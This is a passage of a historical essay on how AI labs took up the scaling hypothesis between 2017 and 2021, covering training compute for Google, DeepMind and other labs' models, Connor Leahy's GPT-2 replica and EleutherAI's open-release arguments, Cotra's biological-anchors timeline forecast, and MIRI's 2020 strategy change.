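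Baidu published the central observation more than two years before Kaplan and colleagues did, but its results made language look like the least promising area in which to apply it. At an exponent of 0.066, halving a word-level model's loss would take about 39,000 times as much text. Hestness and colleagues concluded that language models would need far more data to improve much. They used recurrent networks, which are harder to train at large sizes than transformers, and at most 40 per cent of a billion-word collection. They did not work out how a lab should divide a fixed amount of compute between a larger model and more training text, which was the most practical part of OpenAI's paper.

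The idea also reached OpenAI through Dario Amodei, who had worked on the speech-recognition system Deep Speech 2 at Baidu and later led the research on GPT-3. Hestness and colleagues cite Deep Speech 2 as an earlier system whose errors had also fallen along a power law as the training data grew.

The scaling trend was public in 2020. A rival lab that had not acted on it either did not know the literature or did not believe the trend would lead anywhere important, and the second explanation is enough for Branwen's argument.

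### What Google was spending its compute on

*Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021), written mostly by Google employees, reports when four of Google's largest language models were trained and how much arithmetic each took. It also gives the total arithmetic for GPT-3. The table converts these totals to petaflop/s-days and adds DeepMind's Gopher.

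| Model | Developer | Trained | Announced | Parameters | Dense or sparse | Compute (petaflop/s-days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | Google | September 2019 | October 2019 | 11 billion | Dense | 470 |
| Meena | Google | December 2019 | January 2020 | 2.6 billion | Dense | 1,300 |
| GShard | Google | April 2020 | June 2020 | 619 billion | Sparse | 150 |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 2020 | May 2020 | 175 billion | Dense | 3,640 |
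| Switch Transformer | Google | October 2020 | January 2021 | 1.5 trillion | Sparse | 950 |
| Gopher | DeepMind | November–December 2020 | December 2021 | 280 billion | Dense | 7,300 |

Google's two sparse models, GShard and Switch Transformer, have the most parameters in the table but used much less computation than GPT-3. They are built from many sub-networks called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. GShard used 0.25 per cent of its parameters on each token and Switch Transformer used 0.1 per cent, which is about 1.5 billion parameters in both cases, the size of GPT-2.

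Meena, a chatbot, is the most revealing entry. It had only 2.6 billion parameters, but Google spent more than a third of GPT-3's compute on it, and did so a month before OpenAI published its scaling laws. The rule of six operations per parameter per token gives a rough idea of where the compute went:

$$\frac{1.12 \times 10^{23}}{6 \times (2.6 \times 10^{9})} \approx 7 \times 10^{12}$$

Meena processed about 7 trillion tokens in training, over twenty times as many as GPT-3. The figure is approximate because Meena's design differed from a standard transformer, but Google clearly trained a small model on an enormous amount of text. According to the advice OpenAI was about to publish, this was a poor use of the money.

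Google had more than enough computing power to train a model like GPT-3. It trained Meena on 1,024 of its own chips for 30 days. At the same speed, those chips would have done the computation needed to train GPT-3 in about twelve weeks. But the four Google models in the table together used about four-fifths as much compute as GPT-3.

The record supports much of Branwen's second claim. GShard was a translation system, as he said. Patterson and colleagues note that Google trained T5 only until its accuracy was good enough, while other developers aimed for the best accuracy possible. They also give a "business rationale" for each of their ways of saving energy. But Google was also pursuing scale. A commenter in the July thread pointed out that Google had needed only half a year to build T5, about eight times larger than GPT-2, and had concluded that size was a key component of progress. The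 commenter would not have been surprised by a trillion-parameter model before the end of 2020. Google trained one that October and announced it the following January.

The difference between Google and OpenAI was a technical judgement about how to make models larger. Patterson and colleagues reported that large sparse models can use less than a tenth of the energy of large dense ones with no loss of accuracy, a strong argument for sparse models at a company with a product to run. Branwen still thought in 2022 that sparse models had been a distraction. Neither position looks timid about scaling, since a sceptic would have had no reason to build a trillion-parameter model of any kind.

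Google also turned to large dense models. In May 2021 it demonstrated LaMDA, a successor to Meena, and in January 2022 it revealed that the largest version had 137 billion parameters.

### Eighty-six days without a rival

In August 2020, 86 days after OpenAI posted the GPT-3 paper, a LessWrong commenter wrote that, as far as they knew, nobody had since announced a dense model even as large as Microsoft's 17-billion-parameter Turing-NLG. The commenter excluded GShard because it was sparse. Branwen was still making the same point in his essay at the end of October.

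The commenter explained the count with a theory that a group needs enough resources multiplied by enough fanaticism to do this kind of research. Many companies could have afforded neural networks that recognise images years or even decades before 2012, but on this theory nobody was fanatical enough to try until the computing power cost only about $1,000. The commenter therefore thought it quite possible that rich companies would again pass up an obvious opportunity. One person replied that it is hard to be fanatical without results, and that by 2020 AI had plenty. Another thought it wrong to dismiss GShard, because sparse models created more room for growth.

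The labs' silence after GPT-3 fits what they later disclosed. None of the models in the table was being trained between GPT-3's publication in May 2020 and the start of Switch Transformer's training in October. If Google or DeepMind had finished a dense model of GPT-3's size before May, they would have had some reason to announce it once OpenAI had taken the credit. The lack of any announcement was modest evidence for Branwen's first claim, that they had no such model.

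It was almost no evidence about what they were preparing. A lab that decided in June to match GPT-3 had to collect text, write and test the software, reserve thousands of chips, train for a month and then evaluate the result. Suppose, purely for illustration, that someone thought in May that DeepMind was as likely as not to respond to GPT-3 with a large dense model, and that a lab that did respond had a 5 per cent chance of announcing it within 86 days. The silence should then have lowered that person's estimate from 50 per cent to

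$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.95}{0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.5} \approx 49\%$$

Google had announced T5 and Meena about a month after training them and GShard after two, so a reader could reasonably have become too confident that labs announced new models quickly. A footnote in the current version of *The Scaling Hypothesis* gives a more cautious rule of thumb, that a newly released research paper is more than six months behind the best work inside the leading labs.

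### Gopher, the model nobody could count

DeepMind trained Gopher, a dense language model with 280 billion parameters, within weeks of Branwen's October count. According to *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021), the run took 920 hours in November and December 2020, on 4,096 chips in Google's data centre in Georgia. DeepMind published the paper in December 2021, a year after training the model and a year and a half after GPT-3 became public.

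DeepMind must have started the Gopher project before the training run, since it built its training collection, MassiveText, over several months of 2020, gathering the web pages and computer code in November. These dates do not show whether the work began before or after OpenAI published GPT-3, but Gopher's design suggests that GPT-3 at least shaped it. DeepMind trained Gopher on 300 billion tokens in passages of 2,048 tokens, the same figures OpenAI had used for GPT-3, and Rae and colleagues credit GPT-3 with achieving in practice the gains that the scaling laws had predicted.

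Training Gopher took about 7,300 petaflop/s-days of computation, about twice as much as GPT-3. That total includes some repeated work. To save memory, DeepMind's software discarded some intermediate results and recomputed them when needed, which added a third to the arithmetic. Without the repetition, the figure is about 5,500, or one and a half times GPT-3's. By either measure, the increase was far smaller than the hundredfold leap that Jones feared.

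Still, Gopher's results contradicted Branwen's last two claims. Gopher beat the best published language-model results on about 81 per cent of the tasks that Rae and colleagues could compare. Its margins were largest on questions of fact and general knowledge, and it scored slightly below the record on two tests of common sense, HellaSwag and WinoGrande. DeepMind had a model with these scores seven months after GPT-3's paper, which it should not have had if rivals were too set in their ways to overtake OpenAI until too late. OpenAI had presumably made progress too, and outsiders could see no more of its unfinished work than of DeepMind's.

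DeepMind finished training Gopher in December 2020, but for most of 2021 people outside the company had no published way to learn about it. In April 2021, a study by Patterson and colleagues, including Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI work, gave the most detailed public account of the resources used to train large language models. It covered five models, including Meena and Switch Transformer, which had been trained at the same Georgia site as Gopher. It left out Gopher, which had used more compute than those five combined. A careful reader would have concluded that GPT-3 was the largest dense model any of these companies had trained.

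The long delay may have innocent explanations. Testing may have taken much of the time, since Rae and colleagues evaluated six sizes of model, from 44 million parameters up, on 152 tasks, and also studied toxic and biased output. DeepMind may also have seen no advantage in telling competitors. Whatever the reason, its silence misled both people who feared a race and alignment researchers deciding whether to study large language models about how many labs were training such models.

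### What Gopher does to the diagnosis

Branwen had said that DeepMind would spend heavily once somebody found a design that scaled. GPT-3 was such a design, and DeepMind did spend heavily. But he had wrongly expected DeepMind not to recognise GPT-3 as the signal to do so.

Gopher is weaker evidence about whether DeepMind had come to believe the strong scaling hypothesis. Hassabis is one of the paper's many authors, and its summary sheet lists, as one use of the model, understanding how strong language models can contribute to general intelligence. But a lab can train one large model to test the hypothesis. Rae and colleagues describe language models as an ingredient of intelligence, and they found that scale helped logical and mathematical reasoning less than it helped reading comprehension or fact-checking. Someone at DeepMind who believed that reasoning needed its own module could have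 taken that finding as support. Later statements by people inside the labs about their beliefs are better evidence on this question than the existence of a model.

The run also tested the claim that copying OpenAI would be fairly easy. Gopher's parameters and the extra values that the training method stored for them took up about 2.5 terabytes, while each processor core had 16 gigabytes of memory. DeepMind split the data across many chips using techniques that Microsoft, Nvidia and Google researchers had already published. Jones had worried in July that working out how to connect so many chips might take more than a few months. DeepMind lost about 10 per cent of its efficiency to connecting Google's chips, and by November it had linked four of Google's 1,024-chip clusters.

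Other parts of Gopher's training went badly. DeepMind stored the parameters in a low-precision format to save memory, and discovered afterwards that many of the adjustments had been too small to register, so whole layers had almost stopped learning. A training method that used less memory worked well at 1.4 billion parameters but became unstable at 7 billion. Rae and colleagues wrote that the cost ruled out training Gopher more than once. These were the kinds of problems Branwen meant when he warned against underestimating the amount of tweaking. A lab could copy the recipe in half a year and still get worse results than it should.

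### Other labs, from Seoul to Redmond

In his July comment, Branwen said he would watch whether organisations beyond "the usual suspects" began to build such models. His list of suspects included Microsoft, Nvidia, Google, DeepMind, Facebook and the volunteers working on open replicas of OpenAI's models. The following table lists other large models in order of announcement.

| Model | Developer | Announced | Parameters | Dense or sparse |
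|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing-NLG | Microsoft | February 2020 | 17 billion | Dense |
| PanGu-α | Huawei, China | April 2021 | 200 billion | Dense |
| HyperCLOVA | Naver, South Korea | May 2021 | 204 billion | Dense |
| LaMDA | Google | May 2021 | 137 billion | Dense |
| Wu Dao 2.0 | Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | June 2021 | 1.75 trillion | Sparse |
| Jurassic-1 | AI21 Labs, Israel | August 2021 | 178 billion | Dense |
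| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | October 2021 | 530 billion | Dense |
| ERNIE 3.0 Titan | Baidu and Peng Cheng Laboratory, China | December 2021 | 260 billion | Dense |

Huawei announced a dense model larger than GPT-3 eleven months after OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper, and Naver, a search company, announced another a month later. By the end of 2021, at least six dense models larger than GPT-3 had been announced, including DeepMind's Gopher. A parameter count does not show how good a model was or how long its developer trained it, but it does show that the developer chose to pay for a larger model.

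In his essay, Branwen noted interest in general AI in China and little of the reflexive opposition he saw in the West. But he was doubtful about Chinese AI because he thought money for surveillance and online shopping had drawn companies away from other work, and he thought outsiders might be overestimating it. The Chinese models of 2021 are evidence against his doubts about the willingness to scale. They also make it harder to argue that silence on an English-language forum could have contained the idea, since their developers had OpenAI's published recipe.

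Microsoft announced Turing-NLG, then the largest dense language model, before GPT-3 appeared. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in a Microsoft data centre, and Microsoft later joined Nvidia to build a model with three times as many parameters. Of all the labs, Microsoft fits Branwen's picture of a timid industry worst, though he had listed it among the suspects rather than the sceptics.

Facebook had the chips and researchers to train a dense language model of GPT-3's size, but it had not announced one by the end of 2021. In 2022 Branwen said this puzzled him. Facebook was still investing heavily in hardware, and he thought its most interesting work, on learning from audio and video, was very much in the spirit of scaling. Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist, continued to scoff at the scaling hypothesis, and Branwen suspected that this discouraged enthusiasts inside the company from proposing bold projects.

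A commenter in July 2020 asked about Tesla, guessing from its public talks that it was spending well over $10 million on each training run for self-driving cars. Branwen thought Tesla irrelevant to general AI because it worked on one narrow problem and published nothing. He was probably right about its aims, but he acknowledged in his reply that he knew only what an executive had chosen to say in occasional talks.

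### Who had the finding, who had the money and who acted

A lab had access to the finding if its researchers had measured the trend or could read about it, but its managers did not necessarily believe it.

| Lab | The finding | The budget | What it had done by the end of 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Measured it for transformers by January 2020 | Raised it by creating a company that could take investors' money | Trained GPT-3 and published the results |
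| Google | Had built T5 and seen the value of size | Ample | Scaled sparse models first, then LaMDA |
| DeepMind | Using it by November 2020 | Ample, through Google | Trained Gopher and kept it private for a year |
| Microsoft | Acting on it by February 2020 | Ample | Built two record-sized dense models, the second with Nvidia |
| Baidu | Measured it in 2017 | Large | Announced a model larger than GPT-3 four years later |
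| Facebook | Available in print | Ample | Announced no dense model of GPT-3's size |
| Huawei and Naver | Available in print | Large | Exceeded GPT-3's size within a year |

Baidu is the best evidence for Branwen's view that conviction was scarcer than knowledge or money, because it published the scaling trend and then left others to exploit it in language modeling for about four years. DeepMind is the best evidence against his view that rivals would stay unconvinced.

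These dates also limit how much harm Branwen's comment could have done. He posted it in late July 2020, and DeepMind began training Gopher that November. Even if the comment persuaded someone there the same day, it could not have brought the start of training forward by much more than three months (*m* in the earlier estimate). The dates don't rule out that it helped persuade DeepMind, but DeepMind had GPT-3's paper two months before the comment and copied its settings exactly. The limit is much looser for Google's dense models. Facebook had the most time to be persuaded but apparently paid no attention.

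## 2019–2021: Connor Leahy's two decisions about releasing a replica

While companies such as DeepMind kept their large models private, Connor Leahy twice decided whether to release one. In June 2019 he announced that he would release a copy of GPT-2, and a week later he decided not to. In 2020 he helped found a group to build an open model like GPT-3, and in 2021 the group released three smaller models. He explained both decisions at length and cited safety as a reason for each.

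### A student's copy of GPT-2

On 6 June 2019 Leahy published two posts, one about how he had trained his replica of GPT-2 and one about why he meant to release it. In the first, *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019), he described himself as an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich who had taught himself machine learning and had never used a transformer before. Google gave him free time on its TPUs, chips designed for neural networks, through a programme for researchers. He trained the full 1.5-billion-parameter model for about a week, on hardware he said was more powerful than OpenAI's. The project took him about 200 hours and cost €600 to €800. He planned to release the model on 1 July unless somebody gave him a convincing reason not to.

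OpenAI withheld GPT-2, hoping to limit who could reproduce it at first. Less than four months later, Connor Leahy, a student, believed he had reproduced it.

In the second post, of about 11,000 words, Leahy argued that models like GPT-2 might push people to deal better with misinformation online. He did not think automatic detectors would solve the problem, because people who relied on one would only be moving their trust from their own judgement to a machine. He asked readers to argue with him and promised to retract anything they showed to be wrong.

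### The argument that changed his mind

Jack Clark, Alec Radford and Jeff Wu of OpenAI talked to Leahy for about an hour. They told him about the company's internal discussions and the possible dangers of the model. He appreciated their openness but was still not convinced.

Buck Shlegeris of MIRI then persuaded Leahy not to release his replica, with an argument that did not depend on GPT-2 being dangerous. Leahy explained it on 13 June in "The Hacker Learns to Trust". He wrote that somebody would eventually build something truly dangerous, and by then researchers would need a habit of respecting one another's safety concerns, including those that turned out to be wrong. Researchers who expected ridicule for delaying a release, or expected a rival to publish first, would not delay. Leahy feared a "race to the bottom" in safety precautions. He still stood by most of what he had written about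 GPT-2 itself.

On LessWrong, some readers praised him for avoiding what Bostrom calls the unilateralist's curse. If several people can each release something without the others' consent, the most optimistic of them decides for everyone. Suppose, for illustration, that ten groups could each release a harmful model, and that each had a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one would release it is

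$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 65\%$$

Leahy reduced this risk by publishing his reasoning and waiting for objections. But his restraint could keep such a model private only if everyone else able to build one also held back. Two master's students from Brown University, who had no experience of language modelling either, released their own 1.5-billion-parameter copy of GPT-2. In *OpenGPT-2*, they argued that so many people could replicate GPT-2 that the release was reasonable, especially since such models were also the best tool for countering machine-written text.

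OpenAI released its own full model that November. In the accompanying report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) wrote that "security through obscurity" was no longer a valid strategy because OpenAI had already described the model and motivated people could replicate it.

### A weak replica

Leahy's model was much worse than GPT-2. In his *Addendum* (2019), he admitted that he had mixed test text into the training data and used measures he did not fully understand. OpenAI helped him make a proper comparison. Its scores are perplexities, roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, so lower is better.

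| Test | GPT-2 | Leahy's replica |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText2 (Wikipedia articles) | 18.67 | 43.79 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 8.63 | 109.47 |
| Penn Treebank (mostly news text) | 36.51 | 202.29 |

Leahy thought his model was probably less dangerous than even the smallest GPT-2. He had as much hardware as OpenAI and had followed the published design, but the paper left out many training details. He also had to collect his own text and use a different method of adjusting the parameters, because the usual one needed too much memory. So in 2019, knowing that a model was possible and roughly how to build it was not enough to reproduce it.

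Several readers concluded that Leahy had given up nothing by withholding the replica. One suggested that he had changed his mind because people of high standing had treated him with respect. Another answered that his hour with OpenAI, the most prestigious party involved, had not changed his mind. Leahy called the decision mostly symbolic. He wrote that the replica's failure had made him more inclined to release it, since it removed most of the safety concerns, but that he wanted cooperation to be the default before somebody succeeded in making a replica. He also thought others might save compute by starting from his model.

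Another critic thought Leahy should have written to OpenAI privately instead of issuing a public ultimatum. A defender replied that Shlegeris, whose argument changed Leahy's mind, would not have contacted him without the public post, and Shlegeris confirmed this.

### EleutherAI and its models

In July 2020, while Jones and Branwen were arguing about what Google would do, Leahy was chatting about GPT-3 on the messaging service Discord. According to the Open Source Initiative's *When hackers take on AI*, he joked that the group should give OpenAI a run for its money. Another member took him seriously. Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao started a Discord server for people who wanted to replicate GPT-3 and soon named it EleutherAI, after the Greek word for liberty.

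In a post marking its first anniversary, EleutherAI recalled that its founders had not expected to get very far. Leahy still had access to Google's chips from his GPT-2 project. OpenAI had not released its training text, so volunteers assembled their own, the Pile, and published it on 1 January 2021. The next day they announced that CoreWeave, a cloud-computing company, would lend them chips to train a model of GPT-3's size. In return, CoreWeave asked them to publish the model's weights (its trained parameter values), make a compressed version that would be easier to run, and thank the company publicly.

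| Model | Released | Parameters | Share of GPT-3's 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | March 2021 | 1.3 billion | 0.7% |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | March 2021 | 2.7 billion | 1.5% |
| GPT-J | June 2021 | 6 billion | 3.4% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | Early 2022 | 20 billion | 11% |

The Batch's *Language Models Want to Be Free* had reported Leahy's hope that the full-sized model might be ready as early as August 2021. A worldwide chip shortage prevented this. EleutherAI had code that could train a 175-billion-parameter model but lacked the hardware to do so.

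GPT-J was still useful. EleutherAI said it performed about as well as OpenAI's 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 and as Curie, one of the models available through OpenAI's API. In two years, Leahy and his collaborators had gone from a failed copy to one that performed about as well as the original of the same size.

### Why release it?

InfoQ (2021) reported that Leahy had answered concerns about misuse on EleutherAI's blog. The post, EleutherAI's *Why Release a Large Language Model*, begins by calling the safety concerns reasonable. Its argument runs as follows:

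1. The dangerous information was that a model like GPT-3 could be built, and that doing so was simple. More than 99 per cent of the damage from GPT-3 was done when OpenAI published the paper.
2. If the scaling laws hold, any well-funded group can get such a model by spending more. OpenAI itself had estimated a lead of about six months at best.
3. The most dangerous 1 per cent of bad actors probably cause more than 99 per cent of the harm, and nobody can keep the technology from them.
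4. Safety researchers with little money cannot train large models. They need the weights, especially for interpretability, the study of what a network computes internally.
5. GPT-3 exists and has not caused a catastrophe, so models of that size are safe enough to study, and researchers should study them before larger ones become dangerous.

EleutherAI took seriously the possibility that the first AI able to transform the world would be a scaled-up transformer. It therefore ruled out releasing a model with a quadrillion parameters, nearly 6,000 times as many as GPT-3, because nobody could know what such a model might do.

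The first step repeats Wiener's remark about the atomic bomb, which Branwen had quoted. By mid-2021 the models from Huawei and Naver supported the second step, and EleutherAI cited both models. But its further claim that if volunteers could build such a model, "just about anyone can" was overstated, because the volunteers depended on chips from Google and CoreWeave and had not built a model as large as GPT-3.

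The third step needed more evidence than EleutherAI gave. Solaiman and colleagues had found that people who discussed misusing GPT-2 on public forums showed little technical understanding. Such people could not train a model but might download one. Releasing weights to them is harmless only if they would do little damage with the model, as EleutherAI assumed. OpenAI had found no real misuse, which gave that assumption some support.

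The fourth step of EleutherAI's argument was the strongest, but the models EleutherAI released in 2021 only partly supported it. One reason to want large models was that some abilities, such as gains from few-shot prompts, appear only at larger sizes. The version of GPT-3 closest in size to GPT-J had been poor at arithmetic. Researchers could use GPT-J to look inside a fairly capable network, but probably not to study the abilities that had made GPT-3 surprising.

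Leahy's 2019 argument does not appear in the 2021 post. EleutherAI went ahead over objections it called reasonable, although "The Hacker Learns to Trust" had asked researchers to respect such concerns even when they doubted their merit. One explanation is that he no longer saw OpenAI's secrecy as a safety measure. EleutherAI wrote that putting a model behind a paid API cost a company little and looked like "security theatre", while troll farms and recommendation algorithms did more harm. It compared language models to Photoshop, which society had adapted to without banning.

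### Objections from people worried about AI risk

Some alignment researchers asked Leahy why he needed new models when he could study GPT-2. They expected the interesting properties to exist in smaller models too, and challenged him to name three experiments that required a larger one. He thought he could name three, but he also thought the request missed the point, because he expected to learn most from building the models and examining them closely.

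Others accused EleutherAI of drawing attention to scaling and so speeding up the race. Leahy replied in 2022 that the accusation was hindsight bias. He said everybody at OpenAI, Google Brain and DeepMind already knew about scaling, and only the alignment community did not. DeepMind trained Gopher before EleutherAI had released any model, which supports his claim about DeepMind. The claim fits Google Brain less well, which put most of its effort in 2020 into sparse models.

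Michaël Trazzi, who interviewed Leahy in 2022, tried to estimate the net effect. He used the harm done by publishing the GPT-3 paper as his unit, and gave a range for each effect that he thought 80 per cent likely to contain the true value:

| Effect of EleutherAI | Range (−1 = harm of the GPT-3 paper) |
|---|---|
| Publishing the Pile | −0.4 to −0.1 |
| Interesting more researchers in scaling | −0.1 to −0.025 |
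| Models it might still release | −1 to −0.1 |
| Releasing GPT-J | −0.4 to 0.2 |
| Interesting machine-learning researchers in alignment | 0.2 to 1 |
| Core members moving into alignment work | 0.25 to 1 |
| Interesting alignment researchers in prosaic alignment | 0.1 to 0.5 |
| Creating a place where the two groups could talk | 0.35 to 0.8 |

Trazzi added the ends of the ranges to get −1 to 3.275, though he acknowledged that probabilities do not combine this way, and concluded that EleutherAI was plausibly good overall. The numbers are one sympathetic person's guesses, but nearly all the benefit in them comes from persuading and gathering people, and the middle of his range for GPT-J is slightly negative. If EleutherAI was right that the paper did over 99 per cent of the damage, releasing the weights could have added only about 0.01 units of harm, a fortieth of what Trazzi allowed for.

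He also asked what choice the founders had once the project was well under way, other than deleting the server and telling volunteers that months of work would stay private. Another reader thought this described a general pattern that could contribute to existential risks from technology. The same pressure applies to a company that has already paid for a training run.

### An idea and a working model

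Stating that scaling works mainly helps organisations that can afford the compute, while releasing weights mainly helps people who can't afford to train their own model. Google would have learned little from GPT-J, but a university student or a spammer could download it. Somebody who feared a race between large labs therefore had more reason to regret OpenAI's scaling paper than GPT-J, and the reverse was true for somebody who feared automated spam.

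Access to training code and data also saves time, especially for groups with the fewest resources. The forum analysis *Publication decisions for large language models* estimates that if OpenAI had published its training code, EleutherAI would have finished GPT-NeoX-20B about two months earlier, with a plausible range of one to six months, and Meta would have finished OPT-175B, its copy of GPT-3, about two weeks earlier. These are one analyst's judgements, but they fit Leahy's experience in 2019, when missing training details held back his replica more than a lack of hardware did.

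An essay can convince a safety researcher that language models matter, but the researcher can't examine a network's internal values without the weights, which OpenAI's API did not provide. Leahy pointed to research that used his group's models, including work by David Bau's laboratory on finding and editing the facts stored in GPT-J. Redwood Research, an alignment organisation, used GPT-Neo.

### Looking back

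EleutherAI has continued to defend its releases. In a statement prepared for the US Senate, Stella Biderman, one of its leading members, said its founders had felt that withholding GPT-3 stifled research on the capabilities, limitations and biases of such models. EleutherAI now says that in its early years it gave people access to large models when almost none were public.

Leahy said in 2022 that he did not think releasing GPT-J was a mistake, but that it might have been, and that people who disagreed with him were not being unreasonable. He also denied ever believing in releasing everything. He said EleutherAI had been the first to discover two ways of getting better results from models and had kept them secret. One, which EleutherAI later published, was chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering.

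By then he was running Conjecture, an alignment company that, like MIRI, kept its research private by default. He chose secrecy because he thought work meant to make a model safer might unexpectedly make it much more efficient. He had heard that DeepMind's safety teams wanted to withhold the Chinchilla paper, which corrected OpenAI's scaling recipe, and that colleagues working on capabilities had resisted. He wanted Conjecture's researchers to be able to raise such concerns without risking their jobs or promotions. He led the company until 2026, and Wikipedia's *Connor Leahy* now lists him as US director of ControlAI, a non-profit that works to prevent human extinction from AI.

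## 2020–2021: Turning alignment researchers and funders toward language models

Leahy claimed that everybody at the leading labs knew about scaling and only the alignment community did not. If he was right, the main benefit of discussing scaling openly was that it could change what alignment researchers worked on. Safety methods tend to suit particular kinds of system. If general AI will be a much larger model of the same kind as GPT-3, researchers can practise on GPT-3 and see which methods still work on the next model. If it has some other design, much of that practice will be wasted.

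### "A hypothetical kind of AI"

In the July 2020 thread about Google's plans, Andy Jones complained that much AI safety work seemed likely to help make "a hypothetical kind of AI" safe, rather than the kind that labs were building. He hesitated to criticise, because he had only started worrying about AI that June. He thought the mismatch arose because many researchers had prepared for the worst case, in which a seemingly harmless program improves itself until it is dangerous.

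A reader replied with a thought experiment about a tiny safety organisation that, around 2010, tried to align scaled-up versions of that year's best AI. Early concrete results might have brought it talent and money, which it could have moved to deep learning once deep learning began to succeed. But much of its work would have been a dead end, and by 2015 it might have been a laughingstock that had discredited the whole field. The reader's worst case was a hostile takeover, which the reader said had happened in nanotechnology when established scientists exiled the field's founder, Eric Drexler, and spent the federal money on ordinary materials science. Another reader thought the organisation could at least have built datasets and leaderboards, which stay useful for years if they are well chosen.

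The thought experiment shows how much the case for redirecting research depends on the scaling hypothesis. An organisation that committed to the methods of 2010 would have had to start again a few years later. Committing to language models in 2020 was a better choice only if later systems would be larger versions of the same models, and OpenAI's curves gave some reason to expect that.

Someone else in the thread listed reasons why a sensible researcher might still not switch:

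- They might think that aligning scaled-up current methods is hopeless, and so work for the case in which AGI takes a long time, even if they expect it soon.
- Their skills might suit other work. Switching might cut their productivity to, say, 0.6 of its former level for a long period.
- They might think it unlikely that AGI will come from current methods.
- They might see no clear opportunities or projects that were ready to start.

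The reason about skills implies a threshold. Suppose, to simplify, that work on current methods is useful only if AGI comes from them, which has probability *p*, and that the researcher's existing work is useful only if it doesn't. Switching is then worthwhile when

$$0.6\,p > 1 - p, \quad \text{or} \quad p > 62.5\%$$

A researcher who gave prosaic AI a 50 per cent chance would be right not to switch to work on language models. An argument that raised the estimate to 70 per cent would change that decision, but one that raised it from 10 to 30 per cent would not. The lack of projects was a different kind of obstacle, because someone could remove it by suggesting new ones.

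### How Cotra turned compute into dates

Open Philanthropy had a similar decision to make about its grants. It probably held most of the money in the field, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*. Ajeya Cotra, one of its researchers, worked from about May 2019 to July 2020 on a forecast of when AI would transform the economy. Cotra (2020) posted it on LessWrong on 18 September as *Draft report on AI timelines*.

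Cotra explained her method in an interview with Filan (2021), *Forecasting Transformative AI*. She defined transformative AI as software that makes economic growth ten times faster, so that the world economy doubles every 2.5 years instead of every 25. As a proxy for its arrival, she estimated when a lab could afford the compute to train a single model that would have this effect if people used copies of it everywhere.

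The estimate starts from the human brain. Her colleague Joe Carlsmith had put the brain's computing power at about 10^15 operations a second, on the assumption that each connection between neurons performs one to ten operations when it fires, about once a second. Cotra then made two adjustments. A transformative model could be somewhat less capable than a person, which saves a factor of ten. But people's designs are usually worse than evolution's, as cameras are worse than eyes, and she took this to cost a factor of about a hundred. With the methods of 2020, the model would therefore need to be about ten times the size of the brain:

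$$10^{15} \times \frac{1}{10} \times 100 = 10^{16} \text{ operations a second}$$

That is the compute needed to run the model. To estimate the compute needed to train it, she used trends in how training compute grows with a model's size, and got three figures from about 10^31 to 10^38 operations. She called these and her other reference points "biological anchors". One of the others was lower, based on the computation a human brain does while growing up, and another was much higher, based on the computation done by evolution. Together, her estimates covered 22 orders of magnitude. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* notes that she spread 90 per cent of the probability across the anchors and kept 10 per cent for the chance that all of them were far too low.

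GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 operations to train, so 10^31 is roughly 30 million times more. Even the thousandfold scale-up that Jones thought companies could afford would have fallen short by a factor of 30,000. Cotra expected the gap to close as algorithms improved, chips became cheaper and labs spent more. Jones and Cotra could therefore agree that larger models would keep improving and still disagree by decades about when they would transform the world.

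Cotra (2022) reports in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* that the exercise gave about a 15 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2036 and a median of about 2050. In August 2022 she moved her own median to about 2040.

### What the funder wanted to know

Cotra told Filan that the most important threshold for Open Philanthropy was a plausible case for a "tens of percent" chance of transformative AI within 10 to 20 years. If that case existed, she said, AI risk should get more money relative to other causes. The funder could also be more specific about what it paid for, because it could probably guess which institutions would build the AI and even which network designs they would use. If the plausible range had been 40 to 80 years, she would have cared more about slow projects, such as working with school students, because the people to persuade would have been the parents of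 future AI researchers.

A belief in scaling could therefore change grants by making transformative AI seem closer and by indicating which systems to study. But Cotra's report mostly confirmed an existing policy. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy had written in 2016 that there was at least a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI within twenty years, and Cotra said the organisation was already provisionally acting on that view before she did the work.

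Taylor had complained in 2019 about secret reasons for short timelines, but Cotra published the assumptions behind her dates, along with a program that let readers enter their own numbers. She asked people not to circulate key graphics from *Draft report on AI timelines* on Facebook or Twitter, but only because the draft might contain errors and did not yet represent Open Philanthropy's institutional view. She did not claim that the information was dangerous.

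Critics soon made use of this openness. Yudkowsky rejected the whole method and expected AI sooner. One admirer wrote that everyone should base their timelines on variations of Cotra's model, much as climate forecasters rely on physical models, but thought her compute requirement was too high. People building language models also read her work. Tomás B., the forum member who had asked for more posts about short timelines, believed that Leo Gao of EleutherAI found Open Philanthropy's more aggressive estimates about right.

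### MIRI gives up its main project

MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy*, published on 21 December 2020, announced that the secret research it had started in 2017 had "largely failed". Nate Soares wrote that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in their search for an alternative to gradient descent to keep it as their main focus. He did not know whether the cause was their execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory. Some staff would leave, some would try to rescue the project, and others would explore new directions.

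Soares said the work was going too slowly, given "our sense of how far off AGI may be". GPT-3 might have influenced that sense, but the statement does not mention the model. MIRI did not turn to the work that others were recommending. Its leaders remained pessimistic about most alignment proposals and thought their next projects were unlikely to resemble what was popular elsewhere. But MIRI already included people who studied current methods, such as Evan Hubinger, who had published an overview of eleven proposals for prosaic alignment that year.

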